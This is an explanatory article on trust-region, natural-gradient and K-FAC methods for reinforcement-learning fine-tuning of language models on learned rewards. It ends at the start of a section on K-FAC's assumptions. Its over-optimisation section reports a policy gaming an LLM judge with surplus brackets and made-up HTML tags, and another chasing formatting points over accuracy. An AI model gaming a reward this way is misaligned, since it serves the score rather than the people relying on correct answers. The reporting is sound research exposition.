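# Trust-region and natural-gradient methods for fine-tuning language models on learned rewards

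## Training a language model on a learned reward, and how it becomes unstable

Trust-region and natural-gradient methods are reinforcement learning techniques that control how far each training update changes a model's behaviour. In reinforcement learning, the model produces outputs, a scoring procedure rates them, and the training program adjusts the model's parameters to make highly rated outputs more likely. For a language model, the rating often comes from a second neural network trained to predict which answers people prefer. Training against this learned reward can collapse because an update was too large. It can also run smoothly and raise the score while the answers get worse, because the second network only approximates what people want. Researchers address both problems by limiting how much the model changes, but they use two different limits, measured from different starting points.

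### From comparisons to a reward model

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) describes the basic recipe in three steps. First, developers train a language model to follow instructions, usually by having it imitate example answers (supervised fine-tuning). Second, the model writes two answers to the same prompt, and a person, or sometimes another AI system, picks the better one. A reward model learns from these choices to score any answer with a single number. Third, reinforcement learning adjusts the language model so that its answers score higher.

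The usual bridge from choices to numbers is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 that turns scores into chances of winning. If $r(x,y)$ is the score of answer $y$ to prompt $x$, the probability that a judge prefers $y_1$ to $y_0$ is

$$P(y_1 \succ y_0 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_0)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

A lead of one point means a 73% chance of winning, and a lead of two points 88%. To fit the reward model, the training program minimises the loss

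$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{BT}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y_w,\,y_l)}\big[\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)\big],$$

where $y_w$ is the answer the judge preferred and $y_l$ the other one. A pair that the reward model ranks correctly by one point adds 0.31 to the loss; a pair it ranks wrongly by one point adds 1.31. Only differences between scores enter the formula, so adding the same constant to every answer's score leaves the loss where it was.

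*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard set-up, in which both answers in each pair come from the initial language model. The reward model therefore learns to rank the kind of answers that the initial model writes. The loss doesn't ensure that the reward model is accurate on answers that the language model writes only after it is trained on the reward.

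### The policy gradient

Reinforcement learning treats the language model as a policy: a probability distribution $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ over answers to a prompt, where $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters. The model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, so the probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. The policy gradient is the direction in which a small step of fixed length in the parameters raises the expected score the most:

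$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi_\theta}\Big[\big(r(x,y) - b(x)\big)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\Big].$$

The training program estimates this average from a batch of sampled answers. The factor in front is the advantage, which is the answer's score minus $b(x)$, the policy's typical score for that prompt. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative advantage less likely.

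Many recent experiments use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which calculates the typical score from the batch itself. GRPO samples a group of answers to one prompt, subtracts the group's mean reward from each answer's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation to get the answer's advantage (Zhang, Kim and colleagues, 2026, *Is the Importance Ratio Necessary for Stable Reinforcement Learning in LLMs?*). If two of eight answers to a mathematics problem are right and earn 1, while the other six earn 0, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each right answer then has an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Every token gets its answer's advantage, so the correct opening lines of a wrong answer lose probability along with the mistake.

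The formula assumes that the answers come from the policy being updated. In practice, developers make several updates from each batch to save time, so after the first update, the answers come from an earlier version of the policy, called the old policy. The program corrects for this mismatch with a probability ratio, which is the probability of a sampled token under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one. As the two policies differ more, some ratios become very large, and a few tokens dominate the estimate and make it noisy.

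### Measuring how far a policy has moved

A step of fixed length in the parameters can have almost no effect on the answers, or overturn them. So it makes sense to measure movement in the output distribution, and two measures are common. For distributions $p$ and $q$ over the same tokens, the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence and the total variation are

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_a p(a)\log\frac{p(a)}{q(a)}, \qquad \mathrm{TV}(p,q) = \tfrac12 \sum_a |p(a) - q(a)|.$$

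Total variation and KL divergence are both zero when the two distributions are identical. Total variation is the amount of probability that has to move to turn one distribution into the other, and it never exceeds 1. KL divergence has no upper limit, and its value depends on which distribution comes first. It is measured in nats when the logarithm is natural.

If an update changes a policy's probabilities for "yes" and "no" from 0.5 each to 0.6 and 0.4, the total variation is 0.1 and the KL divergence from old to new is $0.5\log(0.5/0.6) + 0.5\log(0.5/0.4)$, or about 0.020 nats. If the update instead changes them from 0.89 and 0.11 to 0.99 and 0.01, the total variation is still 0.1, but the KL divergence is 0.169 nats, about eight times as large, because "no" has become eleven times rarer. More generally, Zhang and colleagues prove that when a token's probability $p$ changes by a small amount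 $\delta$, the KL divergence is at least about $\delta^2 / (2p(1-p))$, which grows without bound as $p$ nears 0 or 1.

The KL divergence of a whole answer also grows with its length, because it is the sum of the expected divergences at each token. A divergence of 0.01 nats per token adds up to 10 nats over a thousand tokens.

### Learned and verifiable rewards

Some tasks don't need a learned reward. A program can assign a verifiable reward of 1 or 0 by comparing the last line of a solution with the known result or by running code against tests. Ackermann and colleagues place a third type of reward between learned and verifiable ones, in which a language model is prompted to act as a judge. The judge can recognise a correct answer in an unexpected form.

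*GLM-5* (2026) describes a large open model whose training for general conversation combines three types of reward: rules, reward models that output a score, and language models acting as judges. The paper reports that rules are precise but cover only what a rule can express. Reward models give a steady signal but are easier to exploit through superficial patterns. Language models acting as judges are harder to exploit this way, but their scores are noisier.

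Most recent experiments on stability use verifiable rewards, mainly because the field has focused on mathematical and coding ability, where checks are available. Verifiable rewards also make failures easier to diagnose, because if the check is sound, a falling reward means that the optimisation has failed, not a reward model. But keeping such a run stable does not show that a method can cope with an inaccurate reward. Even rule-based rewards leave some room for exploitation. When Ackermann and colleagues gave points for both correct results and correct formatting, the unrestrained policy concentrated on the easy formatting points and lost some accuracy.

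### Three ways for training to go wrong

Collapse is the most visible failure. Zhang and colleagues trained a three-billion-parameter model on Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers by arithmetic to reach a target. With two updates per batch, ordinary GRPO was stable, but training became unstable within 300 steps when they removed clipping. Clipping stops rewarding a change once a token's probability ratio between the new and old policies has left a narrow band around 1. The ratio also corrects for the mismatch between the two policies, but removing that correction made hardly any difference.

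With only one update per batch, GRPO collapsed even with clipping. Reward rose and then crashed, while the policy drifted far from the initial model. Clipping had no effect because the ratio always equals 1 when the program computes it. The collapse took hundreds of steps to appear, so "an update too large" need not mean a single catastrophic step. Zhang and colleagues attribute the collapse to answers whose probability under the policy is already close to 1, for which a given change in probability produces the most KL divergence. Excluding those answers kept training stable, whereas excluding an equal share at random led to collapse within 100 steps. However, a GRPO variant that skips the division by the standard deviation trained without clipping for 300 steps and did not collapse.

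Over-optimisation looks like success on the training curve. In another experiment, Ackermann and colleagues trained two small models on grade-school mathematics problems, with a language model of 1.5 billion parameters as judge. The judge saw the problem, the correct result and the response, and gave a score from 1 to 5. That score rose sharply, while true accuracy peaked early and then declined. The policy had learned to add surplus brackets and made-up HTML tags, which led the judge to overrate its answers. The larger model solved 37.5% of the test problems before training and 1.9% after it. A prompted judge is not a reward model fitted to comparisons, but the same mechanism applies to both. The scorer stays fixed while the policy moves towards answers that it scores wrongly, and each update reinforces the error.

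One remedy is to collect new comparisons from the current policy and retrain the reward model. Ackermann and colleagues trace this remedy to Christiano and colleagues (2017) and note that it can be costly. It also creates a third failure, because retraining changes the reward that the policy is trained to maximize. Suppose that a reward model gives a long answer 2.0 and a short one 1.0, and the policy learns to write at length. In the new comparisons, judges find the long answers padded, and the retrained model gives them 0.4 and the short ones 1.2. Both advantages change sign, but the policy is still fitted to the old reward.

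Retraining the reward model can harm training even when its ranking of answers stays the same. The Bradley-Terry loss depends only on differences between scores, so the retrained model may score every answer three points higher. This shift doesn't affect GRPO, which subtracts the group mean from each score. An algorithm that compares each score with a separately trained prediction of it will treat every answer as better than expected, and reinforce them all, until the prediction adjusts to the higher scores.

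### Limits from two starting points

Limiting how far the new policy moves from the old one addresses collapse. Trust region policy optimisation (TRPO) explicitly caps the KL divergence between them, and proximal policy optimisation (PPO), on which GRPO builds, approximates this limit by clipping. The limit is meant to keep the two policies close enough that a batch of the old policy's answers is still a reliable guide to the new one.

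The limit on distance from the reference policy addresses over-optimisation. The reference policy, as *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) puts it, is usually a frozen copy of the starting model, whereas the old policy is refreshed as training proceeds. This limit normally takes the form of a penalty in the objective:

$$J_\beta(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\,[r(x,y)] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}).$$

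*Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces this objective to optimal control theory and credits its use on language models to Ziegler and colleagues (2019), among others. With $\beta = 0$, the objective no longer includes the starting model, and training may erase abilities that model had. A positive $\beta$ keeps the policy close to the answers on which the reward model was trained. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives this as the statistical reason for the penalty, but also calls it a "trust-region penalty". This usage is common, and it can lead readers to confuse a limit on distance from the starting model with a limit on the size of each update.

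A trust region limits how far each update moves the policy, while a penalty towards the starting model discourages the policy from drifting away from it overall. A long series of updates, each well inside its trust region, can still carry the policy arbitrarily far from the starting model, and a single large update can ruin a policy that has barely moved from it. Neither limit was designed for a reward that changes with retraining. A cap on each update only slows the policy's response to the new scores, and the penalty favours staying close to the same starting model whichever scores are in use.

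Two experiments tested whether a reference penalty can replace the other limit. Zhang and colleagues added a reference penalty with a coefficient of 0.001 to their single-update runs, and the reward still crashed to zero around step 900. *Stable Asynchrony* (2026) describes a similar test in which the old policy lagged well behind the policy in training. A penalty of the same strength failed to prevent collapse and lowered peak accuracy.

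However, these experiments tested a very weak penalty. When it applies to whole answers, as in the second experiment, a coefficient of 0.001 subtracts only 0.1 from the reward for a KL divergence of 100 nats. Zhang and colleagues found that a sufficiently strong KL penalty did stabilise another algorithm that had neither ratios nor clipping. A KL penalty can also be measured from the old policy, the snapshot that generated the batch. The GRPO baseline in *Target Policy Optimization* (2026) uses such a penalty with a coefficient of 0.04, and its runs with sparse rewards collapsed without it. The effect of a KL penalty therefore can't be judged without knowing which policy it is measured from.

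### What recent training runs keep

Large training runs from 2025 and 2026 differ mainly in how they treat the reference penalty. *GLM-5* removes it from reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks to speed up improvement. The objective still clips the probability ratio, with a band from 0.8 to 1.28, and discards tokens whose probability differs by more than a factor of two between the generation and training software. The paper describes this stage as entirely on-policy. If that means one update per batch, the clipping never takes effect, leaving the software-mismatch filter as the safeguard. For agent tasks, where answers come from a mixture of older policies, *GLM-5* drops every token whose probability ratio between the current and generating policies falls outside a set interval.

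Ackermann and colleagues list GLM-4.5 and Olmo 3 among the models trained without the reference penalty, and Kimi among those whose developers kept it for stability. Training curves in *Olmo 3* (2025) show that, as expected, the seven-billion-parameter reasoning model gradually diverged from the reference model while its reward rose steadily.

The objective in *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) keeps both clipping and a reference penalty, which uses a corrected estimate of the KL divergence. It also masks out below-average answers once the policy has moved too far from the one that generated them. The strength of the penalty varies by domain, and the developers found that a weak penalty, or none, can work better for mathematics. The same training stage also covers general tasks, for which a language model scores the answers against a rubric.

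*Scaling Up RL* (2025), which describes unusually long training, gives the most direct defence of the penalty. The penalty kept the policy's outputs varied and reduced overfitting to spurious rewards, although the reference had to be replaced from time to time with a recent copy of the policy. The paper argues that the case for dropping the penalty applies mostly to models that have had no supervised fine-tuning. *Aryabhata 2* (2026), which describes a much smaller run, left out the reference policy, and with it the penalty, because two models did not fit into the memory of two graphics processors.

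The mathematics experiments by Ackermann and colleagues suggest why the answer differs between runs. When the reward came from a rule, the penalty lowered the final accuracy of a model with half a billion parameters from 52.1% to 44.2% and had little effect on a model three times the size. When the reward came from the fallible judge, the penalty raised the smaller model's accuracy from 20.7% to 24.2% and the larger one's from 1.9% to 55.5%. The models are tiny by current standards, but the results fit the choices above, where developers give up the reference penalty most readily when a rule can check the answer.

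## The natural gradient and the TRPO update

Limiting how far a new policy moves from the old one requires measuring how strongly each parameter change affects the output distribution. The natural gradient uses this information to find the small step that increases expected reward the most for a given change in the distribution. TRPO adds a rule for the step's length and checks the result before accepting the update.

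### The Fisher matrix as the curvature of KL divergence

The state $s$ is the prompt and the tokens written so far, and the action $a$ is the next token. Suppose an update adds a small vector $\Delta\theta$ to the parameters. The resulting change in the policy is measured by the KL divergence from the old next-token distribution to the new one, averaged over the states that the old policy reaches.

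This cost is zero when $\Delta\theta$ is zero, and it is never negative. Zero is therefore its minimum, and its slope there must be zero too. A Taylor expansion around that point has no constant term and no linear term, so the first term left is quadratic:

$$\bar D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\theta+\Delta\theta}) \approx \tfrac12\, \Delta\theta^\top F\, \Delta\theta, \qquad F = \mathbb{E}_{s,\; a\sim\pi_\theta}\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)^\top\big].$$

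$F$ is the Fisher matrix, which has one row and one column for every parameter. It gives the curvature of the KL divergence, or how steeply the divergence rises as the policy moves away from its starting point in each direction. *The Efficiency and the Robustness of Natural Gradient Descent Learning Rule* treats the quadratic term as the squared length of the step, so two steps that change the outputs equally have the same length, even if they change the parameters very differently.

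Melo, Abate and Gal (2025), in *Stabilizing Policy Gradients for Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning in LLM Reasoning*, also derive the exact error of this approximation:

$$\int_0^1 (1-\tau)\, \Delta\theta^\top \big(F(\theta + \tau\Delta\theta) - F(\theta)\big)\, \Delta\theta \; d\tau.$$

The approximation's error is zero if $F$ stays constant along the step. If $F$ changes at a limited rate, the error grows at most with the cube of the step's length, so the approximation is good for short steps but can fail badly for long ones.

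### The steepest step within a KL limit

Let $g$ be the gradient of the expected reward, so that a small step raises the reward by about $g^\top \Delta\theta$. The best step under a KL limit $\delta$ solves

$$\max_{\Delta\theta}\; g^\top \Delta\theta \quad \text{subject to} \quad \tfrac12\, \Delta\theta^\top F\, \Delta\theta \le \delta.$$

Because the gain is linear, the best step uses up the whole limit. At that step, no small adjustment can increase the gain without also increasing the cost, so the gradients of the two must point the same way: $g = \lambda F \Delta\theta$ for some positive $\lambda$. Hence $\Delta\theta = F^{-1}g/\lambda$. Putting this into the limit fixes $\lambda$ and gives

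$$\Delta\theta = \sqrt{\frac{2\delta}{g^\top F^{-1} g}}\; F^{-1} g.$$

The vector $F^{-1}g$ is the natural gradient. Compared with the ordinary gradient, it moves less in directions that change the outputs a lot and further in directions that change them little. The predicted gain is $\sqrt{2\delta\, g^\top F^{-1} g}$, so doubling it takes four times the KL divergence.

Replacing $F$ with the identity matrix in the same calculation gives the ordinary gradient. The identity matrix measures the length of a step in parameter space, so the update depends on the parameters' units. If a programmer stores a parameter at ten times its former scale, a gradient step with the same learning rate moves the policy only a hundredth as far along that parameter, although the set of possible policies is the same. The natural gradient moves the policy equally far in both cases.

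Amari (1998), in *Natural Gradient Works Efficiently in Learning*, showed that the natural gradient, not the ordinary gradient, gives the steepest direction when the parameter space has this kind of structure. Kakade (2002), in *A Natural Policy Gradient*, applied the idea to reinforcement learning. A policy has a separate distribution over actions in every state, each with its own Fisher matrix. Kakade averaged these matrices, weighting each by how often the policy visits its state.

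The benefit is easiest to see in a policy with a separate logit (the raw score that softmax converts into a probability) for every action in every state. An ordinary gradient step changes each logit in proportion to the product of the action's advantage, the action's probability and the state's frequency, so the policy learns most slowly about rare actions and rarely visited states. Multiplying the gradient by $F^{-1}$ cancels the last two factors, so each logit changes in proportion to the advantage alone.

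In one of Kakade's experiments, a policy moved between two states, choosing at each step whether to stay or switch. The ordinary gradient first learned to stay in the worse state, because the policy was there more often. The share of time the policy spent in the better state fell from 20% to about one in ten million, and learning there almost stopped. The natural gradient reached the best policy about ten million times faster. This experiment used exact derivatives, so sampling noise did not affect the result. In Tetris, where the gradients came from samples, the ordinary gradient performed poorly and the natural gradient improved quickly. On a smaller board, the ordinary gradient eventually matched the natural gradient's score.

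In *Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization*, Nika, Mandal and colleagues (2024) analyse a version of the natural policy gradient on a learned reward with a reference penalty of strength $\beta$. They prove that its optimisation error shrinks in proportion to $e^{-t}/\beta$ after $t$ steps. The proof covers only log-linear policies, in which an answer's probability depends on a weighted sum of fixed features, so it doesn't extend to a neural network. Taking more steps also doesn't remove the error from fitting the reward to a finite set of comparisons.

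### A policy with two tokens

In a simple example, the policy can only write "yes" or "no" and has a single parameter, the logit $\theta$ of "yes". The probability of "yes" is $p = \sigma(\theta)$, and the Fisher matrix is a single number, $p(1-p)$. With one parameter, the reward determines only whether the step raises or lowers $\theta$. The size of the step is $\sqrt{2\delta/(p(1-p))}$.

If the KL limit is 0.01 nats and $p = 0.5$, the Fisher number is 0.25 and the step is 0.28. An upward step raises the probability of "yes" to 0.57, and the true KL divergence is 0.00997 nats, almost exactly the limit. At $p = 0.99$, the Fisher number is 0.0099 and the step is 1.42, five times as long. An ordinary gradient step with a fixed learning rate would be a twenty-fifth as long at $p = 0.99$ as at $p = 0.5$, if the two tokens had the same advantages in both cases.

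The formula misestimates the KL divergence that the longer step produces. A downward step from 0.99 lowers the probability of "yes" to 0.96 and produces a KL divergence of about 0.017 nats, two-thirds more than the limit. An upward step produces only 0.0066 nats. The formula uses the curvature at the starting point, but the curvature nearly quadruples on the way down to 0.96. The integral above measures this error. A program can avoid it by calculating the true KL divergence after the proposed step and shortening the step if necessary. Halving the downward step reduces the divergence to 0.003 nats.

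The error grows as $p$ approaches 1. At $p = 0.9999$ the formula gives a step of 14.1. A downward step of that size would make "yes" very unlikely and produce a KL divergence of about 4.9 nats, almost 500 times the limit. Kakade added about 0.001 to every diagonal entry of $F$ to handle a related problem, which is that $F$ becomes impossible to invert as a policy becomes deterministic. In the two-token policy, this would cut the step at 0.9999 to 4.3 and hardly change the step at 0.99. A language model often gives one next token a probability close to 1, but all its tokens share the same parameters and $F$ averages over many states, so one such token doesn't set the length of the step.

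### Why the old policy's answers can guide the new one

The derivation so far concerns a small step, for which the gradient predicts the gain. Schulman, Levine and colleagues (2015), in *Trust Region Policy Optimization*, ask how far the policy can move before that prediction becomes unreliable. They start from the performance-difference identity, which they credit to Kakade and Langford (2002). If $\eta(\pi)$ is the expected total reward of a policy, then for any old policy $\pi$ and new policy $\tilde\pi$,

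$$\eta(\tilde\pi) = \eta(\pi) + \mathbb{E}_{\tilde\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t A_\pi(s_t, a_t)\Big].$$

The discount factor $\gamma$, just below 1, gives later rewards less weight. The advantage $A_\pi(s,a)$ compares choosing $a$ and then following the old policy with following the old policy from the start. It equals the expected immediate reward plus the discounted value of the next state, minus the value of the present state. When these advantages are summed along an answer with the same discounting, the values of all states after the first cancel. The sum is then the total reward minus the value of the first state, which is the new policy's total reward minus the old one's.

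The identity is exact, but it requires the states that the new policy will visit, and the program has only the old policy's answers. Schulman and colleagues therefore use a surrogate objective, which keeps the new policy's choices but takes the states from the old policy:

$$L_\pi(\tilde\pi) - \eta(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\, \frac{\tilde\pi(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi(a_t \mid s_t)}\, A_\pi(s_t, a_t)\Big].$$

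The old policy generates both the states and the tokens used in the surrogate, and the probability ratio corrects only for the new policy's different token choices in each state. Suppose an update makes a model more likely to begin a solution with a new method. The surrogate values that opening by the results the old policy obtained from it. It largely leaves out how well the updated policy continues from such openings, because the old policy rarely generated them.

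At the old policy, the surrogate has the same value and the same gradient as the true objective. Away from it, Schulman and colleagues prove that

$$\eta(\tilde\pi) \ge L_\pi(\tilde\pi) - \frac{4\epsilon\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}\, \alpha^2, \qquad \alpha = \max_s \mathrm{TV}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid s), \tilde\pi(\cdot \mid s)\big), \quad \epsilon = \max_{s,a} |A_\pi(s,a)|.$$

The bound contains $\alpha^2$ because an error requires the two policies to disagree both earlier and in the present state. Sampling from both policies with shared random numbers can ensure that, in any state, they choose different tokens with a probability of at most $\alpha$. If they have agreed on every token so far, they are in the same state and the surrogate has no error there. The probability of an earlier disagreement is at most $1-(1-\alpha)^t$ after $t$ tokens, or roughly $t\alpha$. Even after such a disagreement, the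 new policy's expected advantage in the present state can't exceed $2\alpha\epsilon$, because the old policy's choices have an average advantage of zero. The size of the error depends on the product of these two quantities, and adding up the errors over all tokens, with the discount, gives the bound.

Halving the movement thus halves the predicted gain but cuts the possible error to a quarter, so a small enough step in a good direction must improve the policy. Because the squared total variation never exceeds the KL divergence, the largest KL divergence over all states can replace $\alpha^2$ in the bound. KL divergence is also quadratic in the step, so the error remains second order. Maximising this lower bound exactly at every update would never make the policy worse, since the bound equals the true reward at the old policy and never exceeds it elsewhere.

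### What the algorithm gives up from the theorem

With $\gamma = 0.99$, the coefficient of $\alpha^2$ is $39{,}600\,\epsilon$ and the surrogate gain is at most $200\,\alpha\epsilon$, so the theorem can guarantee an improvement only if the total variation stays below about 0.005 in every state. The move from 0.5 to 0.57 in the two-token example is 14 times this limit. *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Qi, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) gives a version with half the constant, which raises the limit only to about 0.01. Language models are normally trained without discounting, which makes the constant infinite, and the paper derives a separate bound for answers of finite length.

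Schulman and colleagues therefore replaced the penalty with a fixed KL limit, which allows larger steps. They limited the average KL divergence over states instead of the maximum, because a separate limit for every state makes the optimisation impractical. An average limit can still allow a large change at a single state. For example, an average limit of 0.01 nats over a thousand token positions would allow a KL divergence of 10 nats at one position if the others did not change.

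Averaging also weakens the theoretical guarantee. Melo and colleagues cite a bound for the average KL divergence from Achiam and colleagues (2017), but its penalty grows with the square root of the divergence. Both the possible loss and the predicted gain are then proportional to the step, so a small step no longer guarantees an improvement. The experimental evidence for averaging is favorable but limited. Schulman and colleagues could apply the stricter limit only to balancing a pole on a cart, using a policy with six parameters, which learned somewhat more slowly than it did under the average limit.

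The algorithm also uses sampled states and estimated advantages, and the theorem does not account for errors in the advantage estimates. With a learned reward, those advantages are estimated from the reward model's score, so even an exact guarantee would apply to that score and not to the true reward.

### A TRPO update, step by step

TRPO begins each update by sampling a batch of answers from the current policy and estimating their advantages, which stay fixed for the rest of the update. It then estimates the gradient $g$ of the surrogate. Every probability ratio equals 1 at the start, so $g$ is the ordinary policy gradient from the same batch.

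Next, the program needs $F^{-1}g$. It can't store $F$ for a large network, but it can calculate the product of $F$ with any vector $v$ in three stages:

$$Fv = \mathbb{E}_s\big[J^\top M J v\big], \qquad M = \mathrm{diag}(p) - p p^\top.$$

A forward calculation first finds $Jv$, the rate at which the logits would change if the parameters moved along $v$. The program then multiplies $Jv$ by $M$, the Fisher matrix of the next-token distribution $p$ with respect to its logits. Finally, ordinary backpropagation multiplies $MJv$ by $J^\top$, which gives a vector in parameter space. Schulman and colleagues estimate that one such Fisher-vector product takes about as much computation as one gradient.

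The conjugate gradient method needs only these products to solve $Fv = g$ approximately. It starts from $v = 0$ and moves along $g$ for as long as that brings it closer to the solution. It then measures the remaining error and chooses a new direction that doesn't undo earlier progress. Each round takes one Fisher-vector product. After $k$ rounds, the answer is the best combination of $g, Fg, \dots, F^{k-1}g$. Schulman and colleagues found that ten rounds worked well and that more did not speed up learning.

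The program then multiplies the direction $v$ by $\sqrt{2\delta/(v^\top F v)}$ to get the full step. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that this replaces the learning rate, since the KL limit and the curvature determine how far the parameters move. A developer still has to choose $\delta$, but the same value can suit different networks more easily than a learning rate can. Schulman and colleagues used 0.01 for every robot and video game they tested.

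The last stage is a backtracking line search. *The Definitive Guide to Policy Gradients in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains that the proposed step may break the KL limit or fail to improve the surrogate, because its direction and length come from Taylor approximations. The program therefore recalculates the KL divergence and the surrogate at the new parameters, without the approximations. If either test fails, it shortens the step by a fixed factor and tries again. If no trial succeeds, it keeps the old policy, as *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) describes. Without the line search, Schulman and colleagues occasionally saw steps so large that performance collapsed. After the update, the program discards the batch and samples a new one.

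Schulman and colleagues also compared this procedure with the plain natural gradient, which used a fixed multiplier in place of the KL limit. They tried multipliers spaced by factors of three and kept the best. The natural gradient did well on the two easier control tasks but failed to make a simulated hopper or walker move forward. TRPO solved all four tasks. Both methods follow the same kind of direction, so TRPO's advantage came from recalculating the step length at each update and checking the result. TRPO beat earlier methods on only some of the seven Atari games they tested, and they ran each variant just once per game.

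### The cost for a language model

The largest policy in those experiments had 33,500 parameters, which gives $F$ 1.1 billion entries. For a language model with seven billion parameters, $F$ would have about 49 billion billion. Fisher-vector products avoid storing the matrix, so in practice the compute required depends on how many times the program runs the model over the batch.

Computing the gradient takes one forward and one backward run, counted here as a single pass. The ten Fisher-vector products take about ten more, for a total of about eleven. Schulman and colleagues reduced this total to about two by calculating the products on a tenth of the data. They reasoned that a rougher estimate of $F$ does little harm because $F$ only measures distance. Each trial in the line search adds a forward run over the whole batch.

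| Part of one TRPO update | Products on the full batch | Products on 10% of the batch |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 1 pass | 1 pass |
| Ten Fisher-vector products | about 10 passes | about 1 pass |
| Each line-search trial | 1 forward run | 1 forward run |

By this count, TRPO requires a lot of computation but is possible at any size. Schulman and colleagues describe the conjugate gradient and line search together as taking only slightly more computation than the gradient. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* disagrees that this makes the method computationally light, because the products and trials still take more computation as the policy and batch grow. The relevant comparison is with PPO, which can split the same batch into parts and make an update from each. PPO therefore makes several updates in a single pass over the data, whereas TRPO needs between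 two and eleven passes, plus the line search, to make one.

The conjugate gradient method also takes a lot of memory. It stores the current solution, the remaining error, the search direction and the latest product, each as long as the list of parameters. With seven billion parameters in 32-bit precision, these four vectors take 112 gigabytes on top of the gradient. Adam, a common optimiser for neural networks, stores two such vectors. Measuring the KL exactly also requires the old policy's full next-token distribution at every position. For a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and a batch of a million positions, that means storing 100 billion numbers, unless the program keeps a copy of the old model and recalculates them. PPO needs only the old probability of each sampled token.

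It is also unclear whether the computational shortcuts that worked on small networks would work on a language model. Ten rounds of conjugate gradient restrict the step to combinations of ten vectors, whether the policy has a few thousand parameters or several billion. If the curvature differs greatly between directions, ten rounds may leave the answer far from the true natural gradient. The line search would still reject a step that broke the limit, but it can't improve a poor direction.

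Papers on language models mostly object to the amount of computation TRPO requires. *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025) describes the Fisher and conjugate gradient calculations as computationally heavy and challenging for very large models, and Qi and colleagues call TRPO difficult to scale. Neither objection is based on an experiment in which TRPO trained a language model badly. Melo and colleagues think that even K-FAC, which approximates $F$ with small matrices, would need too much memory.

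PPO became the standard choice because it was simple and worked well with ordinary gradients and clipping. Developers also keep updates small with low learning rates, often $3 \times 10^{-6}$ or less, and large batches. Melo and colleagues observe that with these settings, the model must generate more answers to learn the same amount.

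## Approximating the curvature with Kronecker factors

TRPO never stores the Fisher matrix, so its conjugate gradient method has to run the network over the data again for every Fisher-vector product. In *Optimizing Neural Networks with Kronecker-factored Approximate Curvature*, Martens and Grosse (2015) instead store an approximation that is small enough to invert. Their method, Kronecker-factored approximate curvature (K-FAC), keeps two small matrices for each layer. The memory and computation needed to store and invert them depend on the size of the layer, not on the amount of data used for the estimate. Martens and Grosse report that an update takes only several times as much computation as an ordinary gradient and makes much more progress.

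### The Fisher block of one linear layer

A linear layer multiplies its input vector $z$ by a weight matrix $W$ to produce the output $h = Wz$. Backpropagation then calculates a signal $u$ for the layer, which is the gradient of the sampled token's log-probability with respect to $h$. The weight in row $i$ and column $j$ multiplies the input $z_j$ and adds the result to the output $h_i$, so its gradient is $u_i z_j$. For the whole layer, the gradient is an outer product:

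$$\nabla_W \log \pi_\theta = u z^\top.$$

Two vectors therefore determine a layer's whole weight gradient from one token. In a layer with 4096 inputs and 4096 outputs, the two vectors have 8192 entries in total, while the gradient has 16.8 million.

Stacking the columns of this gradient gives one long vector, $z \otimes u$. The symbol $\otimes$ stands for the Kronecker product, which replaces every entry of the first matrix or vector with that entry times the whole of the second. The layer's block of the Fisher matrix is the average outer product of the long vector with itself:

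$$F_W = \mathbb{E}\big[(z \otimes u)(z \otimes u)^\top\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[z z^\top \otimes u u^\top\big].$$

This is still exact. K-FAC then replaces the average of the products with the product of the averages:

$$F_W \approx Z \otimes U, \qquad Z = \mathbb{E}[z z^\top], \quad U = \mathbb{E}[u u^\top].$$

$Z$ describes how large each of the layer's inputs usually is and which inputs tend to rise and fall together. $U$ describes the signals in the same way.

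The inverse of a Kronecker product is the Kronecker product of the inverses, and multiplying a stacked matrix by a Kronecker product is the same as multiplying the original matrix from both sides. If $G$ is the ordinary gradient of the expected reward with respect to $W$, K-FAC's estimate of the natural gradient is

$$\Delta W = U^{-1}\, G\, Z^{-1}.$$

*Scalable trust-region method for deep reinforcement learning using Kronecker-factored approximation* (Wu, Mansimov and colleagues, 2017) gives the two inverses in the opposite order, but that order doesn't fit the matrix shapes in the paper's derivation.

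Suppose a layer has two unrelated inputs, one typically ten times as large as the other. The weights on the larger input tend to get gradients ten times as large, and each change in those weights also has ten times the effect on the output. An ordinary gradient step therefore changes the output a hundred times as much through the larger input as through the smaller one. Multiplying by $Z^{-1}$ divides the gradient for the larger input by a hundred relative to the other, so both inputs contribute equally to the change in output. $U^{-1}$ makes a similar correction on the output side, shortening the step for outputs to which the model's predictions are very sensitive.

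### What K-FAC assumes

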